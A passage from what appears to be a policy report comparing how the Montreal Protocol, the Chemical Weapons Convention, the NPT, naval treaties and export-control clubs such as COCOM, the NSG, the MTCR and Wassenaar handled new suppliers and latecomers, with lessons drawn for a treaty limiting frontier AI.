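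| Trade ban | None | Written into the treaty | Starts in 1990 |
| International limits on CFCs | None | A 50% cut by the end of the century | Industrial countries to stop by 1996 |

The ozone hole and the prospect of American regulation come closest to explaining the timing of the ozone treaty. Substitutes helped, but in 1987 most were promised rather than available. A year later, The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* reported that users had found none as efficient and durable as the existing chemicals. Substitutes do more to explain why governments could later tighten the treaty so much.

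The United States also had unusually strong reasons to act. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency put the cost of the treaty to Americans at $21 billion and the benefit at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. It estimated a benefit of about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted. These figures depend on long-range forecasts, but the benefit of acting alone would exceed the cost unless the estimates were off by a factor of more than sixty. With so much to gain, the US government would have wanted a treaty even if there had been many more producers.

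DuPont cited "significant trade and economic equity questions" in calling for a worldwide agreement, and DeSombre says American companies preferred uniform international rules to the stricter domestic ones they expected without a treaty. The ozone treaty therefore had to deal with countries that might stay out and take over the market.

### How the trade ban changed the choice

Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft*, argues that a treaty has to change states' incentives so that cooperation pays. The Montreal Protocol did so partly by restricting trade with countries that stayed outside it. McDonald sets out the timetable:

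- from 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members
- from 1993, they could not export CFCs to non-members
- they would list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and then stop importing them from non-members
- by 1994, they would decide whether to ban imports made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics

Non-members that could show they were following the main rules were exempt.

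In Barrett's example of six countries, joining leaves a country 3 worse off on balance, however many others have joined. Lecture slides from Ruhr-Universität Bochum (2021) summarise a later model in which Barrett adds a ban on trade between members and outsiders. The six-country example helps show what such a ban does if we assume that each trading partner a country loses leaves it 2 worse off.

| Other countries already in | Partners lost by staying out | Partners lost by joining | Gain from joining, no trade ban | Gain from joining, with trade ban |
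|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | −3 | −13 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | −3 | −9 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | −3 | −5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | −3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | −3 | 7 |

When three of the six countries are in the treaty, a fourth still prefers to stay out, but once four are in, the other two both want to join. Once all six are members, a country that left would lose 7, so none leaves. The ban on trade with outsiders then does members no harm, because every country is in the treaty.

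But the ban also makes a small treaty less attractive, because its members cut themselves off from most of the world. The Protocol avoided this problem by taking effect only after at least eleven countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no country risked being bound to a treaty with only a few small partners. The United States, the EEC and Japan together fell just short of that share on UNEP's 1986 figures.

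Members also had a selfish reason to enforce the ban. If they cut production and kept trading freely, factories could move to countries outside the treaty, which economists call leakage. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) identifies preventing leakage and deterring countries from staying out as the two purposes that can justify trade restrictions. A punishment is more credible when it protects the punisher's own industry than when it only hurts both sides.

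It also helped that customs officers could, at least in principle, find CFCs inside a refrigerator. But they could not tell whether a factory had used CFCs to clean a circuit board, and in 1993 the members decided that banning products made with CFCs but not containing them was not feasible.

It is hard to say how many countries joined because of the ban. By May 1991 the treaty covered 93% of 1986 world consumption, and some of the biggest users had other strong reasons to join. Taiwan's response hints that outsiders paid attention. In November 1987, two months after the signing, it removed eight CFCs from a list of products it was encouraging its industries to make, although one company still planned to start production.

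### Paying late starters

China and India had not joined the Montreal Protocol by May 1991. They used few CFCs, but more of their citizens were starting to buy refrigerators. The original treaty gave developing countries extra time to comply as long as they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person each year. The two countries had roughly 1.85 billion people in 1986, so together they could have used up to about 555,000 tonnes a year within that limit, nearly half of what the world used in 1986.

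A lack of know-how would not have held them back for long, since Indian companies had been making CFCs since the 1960s. McDonald reported in 1989 that both governments were thought to be waiting to see what help they would get with alternatives to CFCs.

In London in June 1990, the members created the Multilateral Fund to pay the extra costs developing countries faced in giving up the chemicals. They agreed on $160 million for the first three years, plus $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later.

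The fund paid factories to make refrigerators and foam with other chemicals, and it trained technicians and officials. Later it also paid producers to close. In 1999 it promised China $150 million and India $82 million to phase out CFC production.

DeSombre describes how the fund's fourteen-country executive committee, at its third meeting, rejected all the work programmes submitted by the agencies running the fund's projects because the programmes were confusing and overlapped. This gave donors some reason to believe that their money would buy actual reductions.

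In 2000 DeSombre thought that large developing countries might refuse to stop making CFCs, and considered this a more serious danger than smuggling. But China and India ended almost all CFC production before their 2010 deadline. The technology for making some replacements also spread. According to C2ES's *Technological Change Production Sector Under Montreal Protocol* (2015), a few multinationals first held the patents on making hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, which replaced many CFCs, but companies in developing countries later patented their own processes.

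The trade ban and the fund together encouraged countries to join, and their effects are hard to separate. China and India joined after the fund was created and before the 1993 ban on exports to non-members. Joining got them money and let them keep buying chemicals from members. The treaty dealt with the spread of CFC production by paying potential producers to join, and this cost a tiny fraction of the benefits the American agency had estimated.

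### The factories that cheated

In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the American government's atmospheric agency, reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. The rise was around 13,000 tonnes a year, roughly 1% of the world's 1986 consumption of controlled chemicals, and it was too persistent to come only from old refrigerators and foam.

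Measuring stations in South Korea and Japan recorded higher concentrations of CFC-11 when the wind blew from eastern China. Rigby, Park, Saito and others (2019) used these measurements, and weather models to work out where the air had been, to trace at least 40–60% of the global rise in emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency had already found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper.

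Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and closed some illegal producers. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the rise.

The episode shows that a treaty can survive cheating by companies inside a member state if outsiders can detect it and the government is willing to act. But about six years passed between the start of the rise in emissions and the publication of the finding. That delay was tolerable because the damage to the ozone layer from 13,000 tonnes a year builds up slowly. It would be too long for a treaty against training a dangerous AI model, which would also leave nothing in the air for a neighbouring country to measure.

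### Few arsenals, thousands of factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, covers a few states that had chemical weapons and many more that were able to make them. Eight members declared stockpiles totaling about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and Russia and the United States held more than 90% of this. But thousands of civilian factories in dozens of countries make or use chemicals that could help someone produce a weapon, and many of these chemicals are essential to ordinary industry.

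Because the treaty could not ban the ingredients outright, it forbids using any toxic chemical as a weapon and sorts the chemicals that need the most attention into three lists, called schedules. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) receives members' declarations and sends inspectors.

| Group | Example | Limits and inspections | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: almost no peaceful use | Sarin | At most one tonne per country, for purposes such as medical research and defence; regular inspections | Only between members |
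| Schedule 2: some peaceful uses | Thiodiglycol, for inks or mustard gas | Declarations and inspections above set quantities | None with non-members since 2000 |
| Schedule 3: large-scale industrial use | Phosgene, for plastics | Declarations above 30 tonnes a year, and inspections of the largest plants | Non-members must promise peaceful use |
| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary products | Declarations, usually above 200 tonnes a year, and occasional inspections | No special limits |

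Close to 5,000 industrial sites are open to inspection. Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 inspections a year, enough to visit each site about once every twenty years on average, though inspectors visit riskier plants more often. Any member can also demand a surprise inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's limits on trade gave companies a reason to want their own countries to join. The Chemical Manufacturers Association lobbied for ratification before the US Senate voted in 1997. American companies stood to lose export sales if the United States stayed out.

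A smaller group of exporters had begun to control the same trade before the Convention existed. After Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s, Australia brought together governments whose companies had sold some of the ingredients. The Australia Group first met in 1985, with fifteen countries and the European Commission. Its members, now more than forty, agree on which chemicals and equipment should need an export licence. No treaty binds them to the list, and each government makes its own decisions. Iran and other developing countries have complained that the group restricts trade among states that have already accepted the Convention. Russia and China are still not members of the group.

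The United States destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles at a depot in Kentucky in July 2023, after missing the Chemical Weapons Convention's deadlines. The small number of arsenals made destruction easier to supervise, because inspectors could stay at a few plants and watch the work. But the number of producers does not explain why states agreed to the ban. Far more states could have built chemical weapons than had them, and 193 have joined. Nuclear powers kept a much stronger deterrent, and companies could go on making plastics and pesticides under inspection.

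### When a small number is still too many

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to strike. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. But Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017, according to OPCW and UN investigators. They also dropped chlorine, which the treaty bans as a weapon but does not list on any of its three schedules. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical, so no system for counting dangerous chemicals could have kept it out of Syria.

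Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017. In March 2018 someone poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England with a Novichok nerve agent, and Britain blamed the Russian state. The treaty's members did not add Novichok agents to its schedules until November 2019. Germany found a similar poison in samples from the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. The United States has also accused Russia of using the choking agent chloropicrin against Ukrainian troops. Russia denies all these charges.

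Russia and Syria both belonged to the treaty and had officially disarmed. Having few declared possessors made it easier to know whom to suspect, but it did not make those possessors honest or easy to punish. Russia could veto UN Security Council action against Syria or itself. A treaty can therefore fail even when there are few dangerous states, because one of them is too powerful to punish, however well inspectors handle the rest.

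These failures have killed and injured many people, but most countries still think the ban is worth having because each violation does limited damage. As with the NPT, this tolerance of violations would not suit a treaty meant to prevent a single AI catastrophe.

### What could an AI agreement copy?

The treaties depended less on having few producers than it first appears. Having few producers helped governments enforce the Montreal Protocol and monitor the destruction of chemical arsenals. But there were few CFC producers for years before anyone agreed to limits, and the ability to make chemical weapons was widespread when governments banned them. Whether governments could agree depended more on the demand for restraint and on how much would be lost by giving up the chemicals or weapons.

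An AI treaty could copy Montreal's entry rule by taking effect only after states with, say, two-thirds of the world's AI computing power had ratified it. Since the United States and China hold so much of that power, neither would have to stop while the other carried on, and smaller states could not block the treaty by staying out.

The trade ban would be harder to copy. Members could refuse to sell chips or rent computing power to outsiders, much as Montreal's members stopped selling them CFCs. They could not easily refuse goods designed or made with forbidden AI, because these would be hard to identify. Montreal's members had the same problem with circuit boards made with CFCs and gave up trying to identify them. A ban would also have little effect on a country with its own chip industry.

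The draft AI treaty offers followers access to AI infrastructure, which could serve the same purpose as Montreal's fund. The United States and China would probably have to pay most of the cost, which could be far higher than Montreal's given the commercial value of frontier AI. Frontier AI also has no counterpart yet to the CFC substitutes, which did almost the same job as CFCs and let DuPont profit from the ban. Frontier AI companies would be more likely to support limits if they could similarly profit from selling safer systems.

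Negotiators could adopt the Chemical Weapons Convention's practice of matching inspections to risk. Inspectors would constantly watch the few sites able to train the most dangerous models, while thousands of ordinary data centres would file declarations and receive occasional visits. The treaty should probably also forbid dangerous purposes as well as listing thresholds, because a state that wants to cheat can use something not on the list, as happened in the chlorine attacks.

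Both treaties also provide ways to update their rules. Under Montreal's adjustment procedure, a two-thirds majority that includes most developed and most developing members can speed up cuts in chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds even those who voted against it. DeSombre credits this procedure with many of the most dramatic reductions. An AI treaty could use a similar vote to lower a compute threshold as algorithms improved, without members having to ratify a new text. The United States and China might refuse to let other countries outvote them, but they could keep a joint veto and still avoid negotiating a new treaty every few years.

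## What happened to export-control clubs when new suppliers appeared?

The Australia Group is one of several supplier regimes, in which exporting states agree to restrict sales of a sensitive technology. Most, including the Australia Group, have a common list of goods but no binding treaty and no inspectors to check on members. Four other regimes have had to deal with new suppliers.

| Regime | Years | Aim | Members |
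|---|---|---|---|
| COCOM | 1949–1994 | Keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc and China | 17 at its largest |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) | Since 1975 | Stop civilian nuclear exports from helping anyone make a bomb | 7 at first, now 48 |
| Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) | Since 1987 | Stop the spread of missiles able to carry a nuclear weapon | 7 at first, now 35 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Since 1996 | Prevent dangerous build-ups of arms and of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses | 33 at first, now 42 |

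All four adopted their common rules by consensus, which gave every member a veto over changes.

### One seller can be enough

Suppose five countries make a machine, and a buyer would spend $100 million a year on it, split equally among them. If all five refuse to sell, each loses $20 million a year and the buyer goes without. If a sixth country then learns to make the machine, it can make the full $100 million in sales. The other five still lose money by refusing, but they no longer keep the machine from the buyer, so each has a reason to start selling again.

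This assumes the newcomer's machine is as good as the others and as plentiful. If it is worse, or takes years to arrive, the five still gain time by refusing.

A rival inside the club can do similar damage. While the American company Caterpillar waited for licences to sell to the Soviet Union, its Japanese competitor Komatsu took most of the business Caterpillar lost, according to Multinational Monitor (1987). Japan belonged to COCOM, but the United States was restricting more than COCOM required.

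American law required officials to identify controls that had become pointless by assessing "foreign availability", meaning whether the Soviet bloc could freely buy an item from other countries. *Export Controls* (1988), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that these assessments took 16 months on average instead of the 90 days the law envisaged. Some unfinished cases were up to 47 months old. An American company could therefore keep losing sales for years after a control had stopped working.

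### COCOM leaked from the inside

The United States, its NATO allies and Japan founded COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, in 1949. They met in secret and decided unanimously what the Soviet bloc should not be able to buy, according to Bown (2023).

Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, consider the Cold War an unusually favourable setting for export controls. COCOM's members and their allies held most of the advanced technology and feared the same enemy, and at most a tenth of their trade was with the Soviet bloc. Even so, they quarrelled throughout the period about how much to restrict. When relations with Moscow improved in the 1970s, members asked for thousands of exceptions a year. The United States let an American company sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped improve Soviet missile guidance.

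The United States claimed authority over foreign goods that contained American technology, which gave it a powerful way to press its allies. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, it used this claim to try to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to ignore the order and fulfil their contracts.

In the best-known breach of COCOM's rules, companies from two member countries sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines. The sellers were Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company. A Leningrad shipyard used the machines to make quieter submarine propellers, and NATO could no longer track the submarines. Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests but reconsidered after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment in violation of the rules. France defended its sales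 partly by saying that COCOM "did not work very well". The French sales had the same effect on Toshiba as sales by a new supplier outside COCOM would have had.

Outside suppliers became a bigger problem in the 1980s. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* warned that more and more countries could make high-technology products, and that many of them did not belong to COCOM. People the report's panel met abroad also complained that American restrictions on trade among allies destroyed the trust the controls depended on.

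COCOM responded by asking some of these countries to adopt similar controls without joining. British officials told another National Academies panel that this was better than nothing, but they suspected some fellow members of allowing re-exports of controlled technology. The Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers, which The Economist said anyone could buy "at a thousand different places".

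COCOM closed in 1994. New suppliers had made its work harder, but it closed because the Soviet bloc no longer existed.

### How much time did COCOM buy?

The economist Philip Hanson, whose study Lind and Mastanduno call authoritative, concluded that COCOM "probably" delayed Soviet military development. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years.

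The Pentagon later used documents from a KGB defector to produce a very different estimate. It calculated that Soviet spying and purchasing had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. If the lead shrank at a steady rate, it would have been roughly 8–10 years in 1978, at least twice most of the values in Mountain's range.

Neither figure measures the delay COCOM caused, because the Soviet Union would have been behind in electronics even without it. The Pentagon also had reasons to favour both conclusions, since Mountain's showed that controls were useful and the later one showed that they needed tightening.

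Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy held the country back more than COCOM did. Factory managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk trying something new. Managers at one chemical plant made British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and three anticlockwise turns. A Hoover Institution paper also argues that a country's domestic organisation affects innovation more than trade restrictions do. *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* (Marks 2023), by contrast, argues that the controls played a critical role in the West's victory.

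COCOM plausibly delayed some Soviet technologies by a few years, but these estimates do not separate its effect from that of the Soviet Union's own failings. COCOM is therefore a weak guide to how long controls would delay China. Lind and Mastanduno believe that Chinese companies are much better than Soviet ones at learning from foreign technology. The Hoover paper also describes them as generally better at it, but argues that similar organisational problems still hold them back.

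### Nuclear suppliers and India's test

The NPT lets its members sell nuclear material and specialised equipment to countries without nuclear weapons only under international safeguards. From 1971 to 1974, fifteen supplier states met informally in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to try to agree on what this rule covered (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026).

In May 1974 India, which had not joined the NPT, exploded a nuclear device. Its plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main suppliers decided they needed stricter rules that also covered France, which sold nuclear technology but had not joined the treaty either. Seven countries, including France and the Soviet Union, began meeting in 1975 in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The United States and the Soviet Union thus worked together in this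 group while a separate supplier regime restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union.

The group's rules did not stop a private network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s. He first used foreign suppliers to build Pakistan's enrichment plant, then sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His network used companies and middlemen in countries including Malaysia, South Africa and Turkey.

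In *Proliferation Rings*, Braun and Chyba (2004) describe how Pakistan and North Korea apparently traded missile and centrifuge technology without needing the established suppliers. Unnamed officials said that North Korea had begun providing plans for its Nodong missile as early as 1993. Pakistan tested its own version in April 1998, and that same year Khan's laboratory reportedly began sending North Korea blueprints and parts for centrifuges. Because each country had something the other wanted, Pakistan could obtain missiles even when it was short of foreign currency.

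Braun and Chyba warned that such exchanges would eventually make export controls irrelevant unless governments stopped them. That has not happened so far with nuclear weapons. Libya gave up its programme in December 2003, Khan confessed a few weeks later, and North Korea is the only country to have joined the nuclear powers since. Export controls do not fully explain this, because most countries had other reasons not to build a bomb. But the exposure of Khan's network shows that new suppliers do not always keep operating.

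An export-control club has to deter a supplier state or win it over, because it can't arrest a state as police can arrest a smuggler. A summary of a Carnegie Endowment (2010) event describes states as especially worrying suppliers because they have the resources and expertise to undermine export controls. *Beyond Nonproliferation* (Ellis, 2001) lists China, Russia and North Korea as the three most significant secondary suppliers of technology for weapons of mass destruction and missiles. Ellis thought traditional controls barely affected such sales, though they might sometimes slow a weapons programme or make it more expensive.

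The Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted China in 2004. China had been writing nuclear export controls into law since the 1990s, according to its foreign ministry's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010), and by joining it accepted the group's guidelines. Those guidelines restrict reactor sales to countries that do not let inspectors into all their nuclear facilities. Pakistan is one of those countries, but China later supplied it with more reactors, arguing that it had agreed to do so before joining.

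The group dealt with India differently. In 2005 India promised the United States that it would separate its civilian and military nuclear facilities, open the civilian ones to inspection and bring its export controls into line with international lists. It also said it would continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. In September 2008 the group agreed to let its members sell civilian nuclear technology to India, although India had not joined the NPT or given up its weapons.

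India's 1974 nuclear test led to the creation of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so critics saw the group's 2008 waiver allowing civil nuclear trade with India as a reward for defiance. But India had its own nuclear industry by then and could have become a supplier itself. The waiver gave it a reason to follow the group's export rules without giving it a veto over the group's decisions. When India applied for full membership in 2016, China insisted that new members belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India had not signed.

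The Nuclear Suppliers Group marked its fiftieth anniversary in 2025 under a South African chair. According to a statement from the group (2026), members reaffirmed its guidelines and held a seminar with African states that were adopting or considering them.

### Missiles and armed drones

The G7 countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987. Its strictest limits apply to missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. According to CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, American officials based the weight on an estimate of the lightest bomb a new nuclear power might build, and the distance on the geography of Korea.

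Members agree to a strong presumption against selling missiles above this threshold and consider exports of many components case by case. Under a "no undercut" policy, if one member refuses to export an item, the others agree to refuse as well. This removes the temptation to profit from another member's restraint, but it does not bind sellers outside the regime.

North Korea was the most troublesome of the new suppliers. Braun and Chyba link it to the missile programmes of Iran, Libya and Pakistan. It had few exports besides missiles and little interest in joining a club that would have stopped it from selling them. CSIS nevertheless believes that the club slowed missile programmes, made them more expensive and helped to end a few of them. It says programmes stalled or shrank in Iraq, South Africa and Brazil. Iraq is a poor example, because the United Nations ordered it to give up its longer-range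 missiles after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. But CSIS wants looser controls, so its praise for the club's early years is not self-serving.

The regime has worked less well as its former targets have become suppliers. Iran and North Korea now provide missile capabilities to Russia, which is a member of the regime.

The missile threshold in the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) also covers large drones, including the American MQ-9 Reaper. For years the United States turned down many requests for armed drones, while China sold its own to several countries in the Middle East. China had applied to join the MTCR in 2004, but members doubted its export controls and did not admit it.

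Turkey belongs to the Missile Technology Control Regime, but it entered the drone market with an aircraft too small to face the regime's strictest controls. The Bayraktar TB2 carries about 150 kilograms, far below the 500-kilogram threshold, yet Ukraine used it against Russian forces in 2022. A new supplier can thus weaken a control by making something useful that falls below the threshold, much as an AI developer with better algorithms can stay below a compute threshold.

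The United States responded in July 2020, when the Trump administration announced that it would apply the regime less strictly to drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour. Kimball (2020), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*, notes that American arms manufacturers had lobbied for years for easier exports, so foreign competition was not the only reason.

In September 2025 the second Trump administration decided to treat large drones like fighter aircraft, which the regime does not cover. This opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers (Reuters, 2025). An American official said the United States wanted to lead the market "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China" (DroneXL, 2025).

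CSIS argues that American refusals encouraged Turkey, South Korea and Israel to develop their own industries and helped China win customers. It concludes that the United States should export more missiles as well as drones. But although refusing drone sales had stopped working, refusing to sell missiles or missile factories could still have some effect. Far fewer countries can supply a long-range missile than a small armed drone, and selling a factory would create another supplier.

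The State Department said that missile controls had to keep pace with technology, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*. The United States did not need other members' approval to reinterpret the rules, because each government interprets the guidelines for itself. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) therefore survives, but its most powerful member has abandoned one of its main restrictions on drones.

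Governments also created the Hague Code of Conduct, which asks its members to show restraint over ballistic missiles and to be open about their launches. According to *Limiting the proliferation of WMD means of delivery* (2022), it demands less of its members than the MTCR does, in order to attract more of them. Critics still saw it as a tool that countries with missiles were using against countries without them.

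### Wassenaar and the Russian veto

After COCOM closed, its members wanted a successor that could include their former opponents. Almost two and a half years later, they and other countries, including Russia, began the Wassenaar Arrangement. A report by the U.S. House of Representatives lists the Arrangement's early countries of concern as Iran, Iraq, North Korea and Libya. Members agree on a control list, but each decides for itself whether to approve a particular sale.

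In COCOM, a country that wanted to sell an embargoed item needed the other members to agree to an exception, so a single objection could stop the sale. Wassenaar requires consensus to add an item to its list, but not to approve a sale, so a single objection can keep a new item off the list but can't stop a sale.

Russia has used its veto more since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that Russia blocked several additions to the list. Other members cannot easily expel Russia, because it would have to vote for its own removal, according to an analysis cited by WorldECR (2024).

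Some members have instead begun to impose the blocked controls on their own. In September 2025 the European Commission proposed adding quantum technology, advanced computing circuits and equipment for making semiconductors to the European Union's own control list, as described in WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). The new list took effect on 15 November, according to Shibolet's *Developments in Global Trade Controls*.

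Wassenaar's members still agree on less contentious items. At their meeting in December 2025 they updated entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They scheduled their next meeting for December 2026.

SIPRI gives a similar picture of the other surviving regimes. In 2025 they were under strain from the war in Ukraine, but they kept making small updates to their control lists, and no government seriously tried to dismantle them.

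### Admit the newcomer or keep it out?

None of the four regimes collapsed because of a new supplier. Controls on some goods, such as personal computers and armed drones, stopped working, but the regimes continued to restrict other things. More often, new suppliers shortened the delay that a club could impose, or the club absorbed them.

| New supplier | Response | Benefit to the club | Cost to the club |
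|---|---|---|---|
| China, nuclear technology | Joined in 2004 | China accepted the guidelines | China gained a veto and kept selling reactors to Pakistan |
| India, nuclear technology | Received a waiver in 2008 without joining | India opened civilian sites to inspectors and tightened export controls | Members weakened their own rule on inspections |
| North Korea, missiles | Stayed outside | Members kept their rules | North Korea kept selling |
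| China, drones | Stayed outside | Members could keep strict rules | China won customers, and the United States loosened its rules |
| Russia, dual-use technology | Joined at the start in 1996 | Members could exchange information with Russia | Russia can block new controls |

Admitting a country to an export-control club is most useful when the country can supply the technology and is willing to restrict its sales. The Nuclear Suppliers Group gained some influence over a real exporter when it admitted China. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, Russia can veto controls on advanced chipmaking equipment, although it makes very little of it. The other members accepted weaker rules on that equipment and got almost nothing in return.

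A club loses less by excluding a country whose products are scarce or much worse than the members' own. Chinese AI chips still fit this description, but that may change. If China starts exporting large numbers of good chips, the United States and its allies will face the same choice as the older clubs.

It would be hard to admit China to the present system of chip controls, because China is its main target. COCOM could not have admitted the Soviet Union without giving up its purpose, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, had a new purpose and much looser rules. A treaty in which the United States and China both restricted chip sales would also need a new supplier regime. Its members could avoid Wassenaar's deadlock by letting a large majority add items to the control list. India's waiver from the Nuclear Suppliers Group suggests that smaller suppliers could accept the new regime's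 rules in return for trade, without receiving a veto.

A club that withheld dangerous model weights would have less time to respond to a new supplier, because a single developer outside the club could let anyone in the world download such weights at almost no cost.

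## Can cutoff dates and phased duties keep a treaty workable?

A treaty that limits AI would need rules for countries that develop frontier AI after others have signed. Negotiators have dealt with latecomers in two main ways. Grandfathering lets countries that have a capability by a set date keep it and bars all others from acquiring it. Phasing lets every country join but gives some more time to comply.

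### The 1967 line

The NPT is the best-known case of grandfathering. UNODA's text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified, though China had exploded its first device little more than two years before the cutoff. India did not test a device until 1974. Israel probably assembled its first bombs a few months after the cutoff and has never openly tested one.

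The cutoff date was hard to manipulate because it fell eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature, so no government could read the text and then rush to explode a bomb in time. Other countries can also detect a nuclear explosion. If the negotiators had instead asked which countries were able to build a bomb, they could have argued for years about Sweden or India.

The cutoff date is also nearly impossible to change. An amendment needs a majority of all members, including every nuclear-weapon state and every member on the IAEA's board at the time. A country that armed itself after 1966 can therefore join only by giving up its weapons, as South Africa did before it joined in 1991. India and Pakistan have never been willing to do this.

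India objected that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made an unequal position permanent. India would have had to forgo nuclear weapons while China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962, could keep enlarging its arsenal. When the UN General Assembly voted on the treaty in June 1968, four countries opposed it and 21 abstained, including India, according to a list published by the IAEA. France also abstained, although the treaty would have let it keep its weapons.

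In return for accepting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff date, countries without the bomb got a promise of disarmament talks, but no deadline. The treaty's initial term gave them some leverage, because after 25 years a majority of members would decide how long to extend it. They gave up that leverage when they agreed to make the treaty permanent.

### Five navies in a fixed ratio

An earlier treaty grandfathered quantities rather than a yes-or-no status. In February 1922 five naval powers agreed in Washington to limit the total tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers. The *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (FCDO, 1924) allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000 (three-fifths of the American limit), and France and Italy 175,000 each.

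With a few exceptions, no member could start building a capital ship for ten years from 12 November 1921, the day the conference opened and almost three months before the negotiators signed the treaty. Members also had to scrap most of their unfinished ships. The treaty's scrapping lists include thirteen American and six Japanese ships still under construction, though each country could convert two of its condemned ships into aircraft carriers.

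Even this clear date led to a dispute. Japan had put the battleship *Mutsu* into service only weeks before the conference, and the American proposal would have scrapped it. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history website, the compromise let Japan keep the *Mutsu* and scrap more of its older ships instead. In exchange, the United States could finish two similar battleships and Britain could build two new ones.

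Japan had good reasons to accept a lower limit in 1922. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the treaty would also shrink the American fleet and make it less of a threat, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The United States and Britain also agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands. Without a treaty, Japan would have had to compete in a naval arms race with a country that had a much larger economy.

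Twelve years later, Japan objected to the ratio itself. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito told Washington that Japan wanted "the discontinuance of the ratio system". A Japanese statement in Papers Past's *Full Security* complained of "our inferior ratio" and called for a common upper limit. Japan gave the American government formal notice of its withdrawal on 29 December 1934. Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, expressed regret but accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty.

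The notice, reprinted in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), ended the treaty for all five countries after 31 December 1936, because the exit clause let any one of them end the whole agreement with two years' notice. Under the NPT, by contrast, a member can leave with three months' notice and the treaty continues for the rest.

The ratio was only one reason Japan left the treaty. Japan had occupied Manchuria in 1931, and its government had become much more militaristic since 1922. But the ratio gave opponents of the treaty an easy complaint. A member whose defence needs had changed could call a conference to reconsider the terms, but Japan would have needed the other members' agreement to raise its limit this way. A similar freeze on AI chips might cause more resentment. If the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, China would get one chip for every ten American ones,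 a much worse ratio than the one Japan rejected.

### More time for some members

Phasing in duties avoids permanently dividing a treaty's members into two classes. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and Mexico, which qualified for the extra time, was the first country to ratify. But the delay alone did not bring in China and India, whose future production worried the other countries most. They joined only after the members had also created the Multilateral Fund.

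Production in developing countries grew during the delay, and the rules gave governments a reason to allow it. In 1990 the members decided to base each developing country's CFC limit on its average use from 1995 to 1997, unless that exceeded 0.3 kilograms per person, the treaty's ceiling for countries given extra time to comply. A country could therefore get a higher limit by using more CFCs in those years. Even so, China and India together averaged only about 65,000 tonnes a year in that period, less than an eighth of what 0.3 kilograms per person would have allowed. The growth was also small compared with the cuts in industrial countries, which had almost stopped using CFCs by 1996.

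The members used a more elaborate version of this approach in 2016, when they adopted the Kigali Amendment. It limits HFCs, the replacements for many CFCs, because they warm the climate.

| Group | Years used for the baseline | First limit | Final cut |
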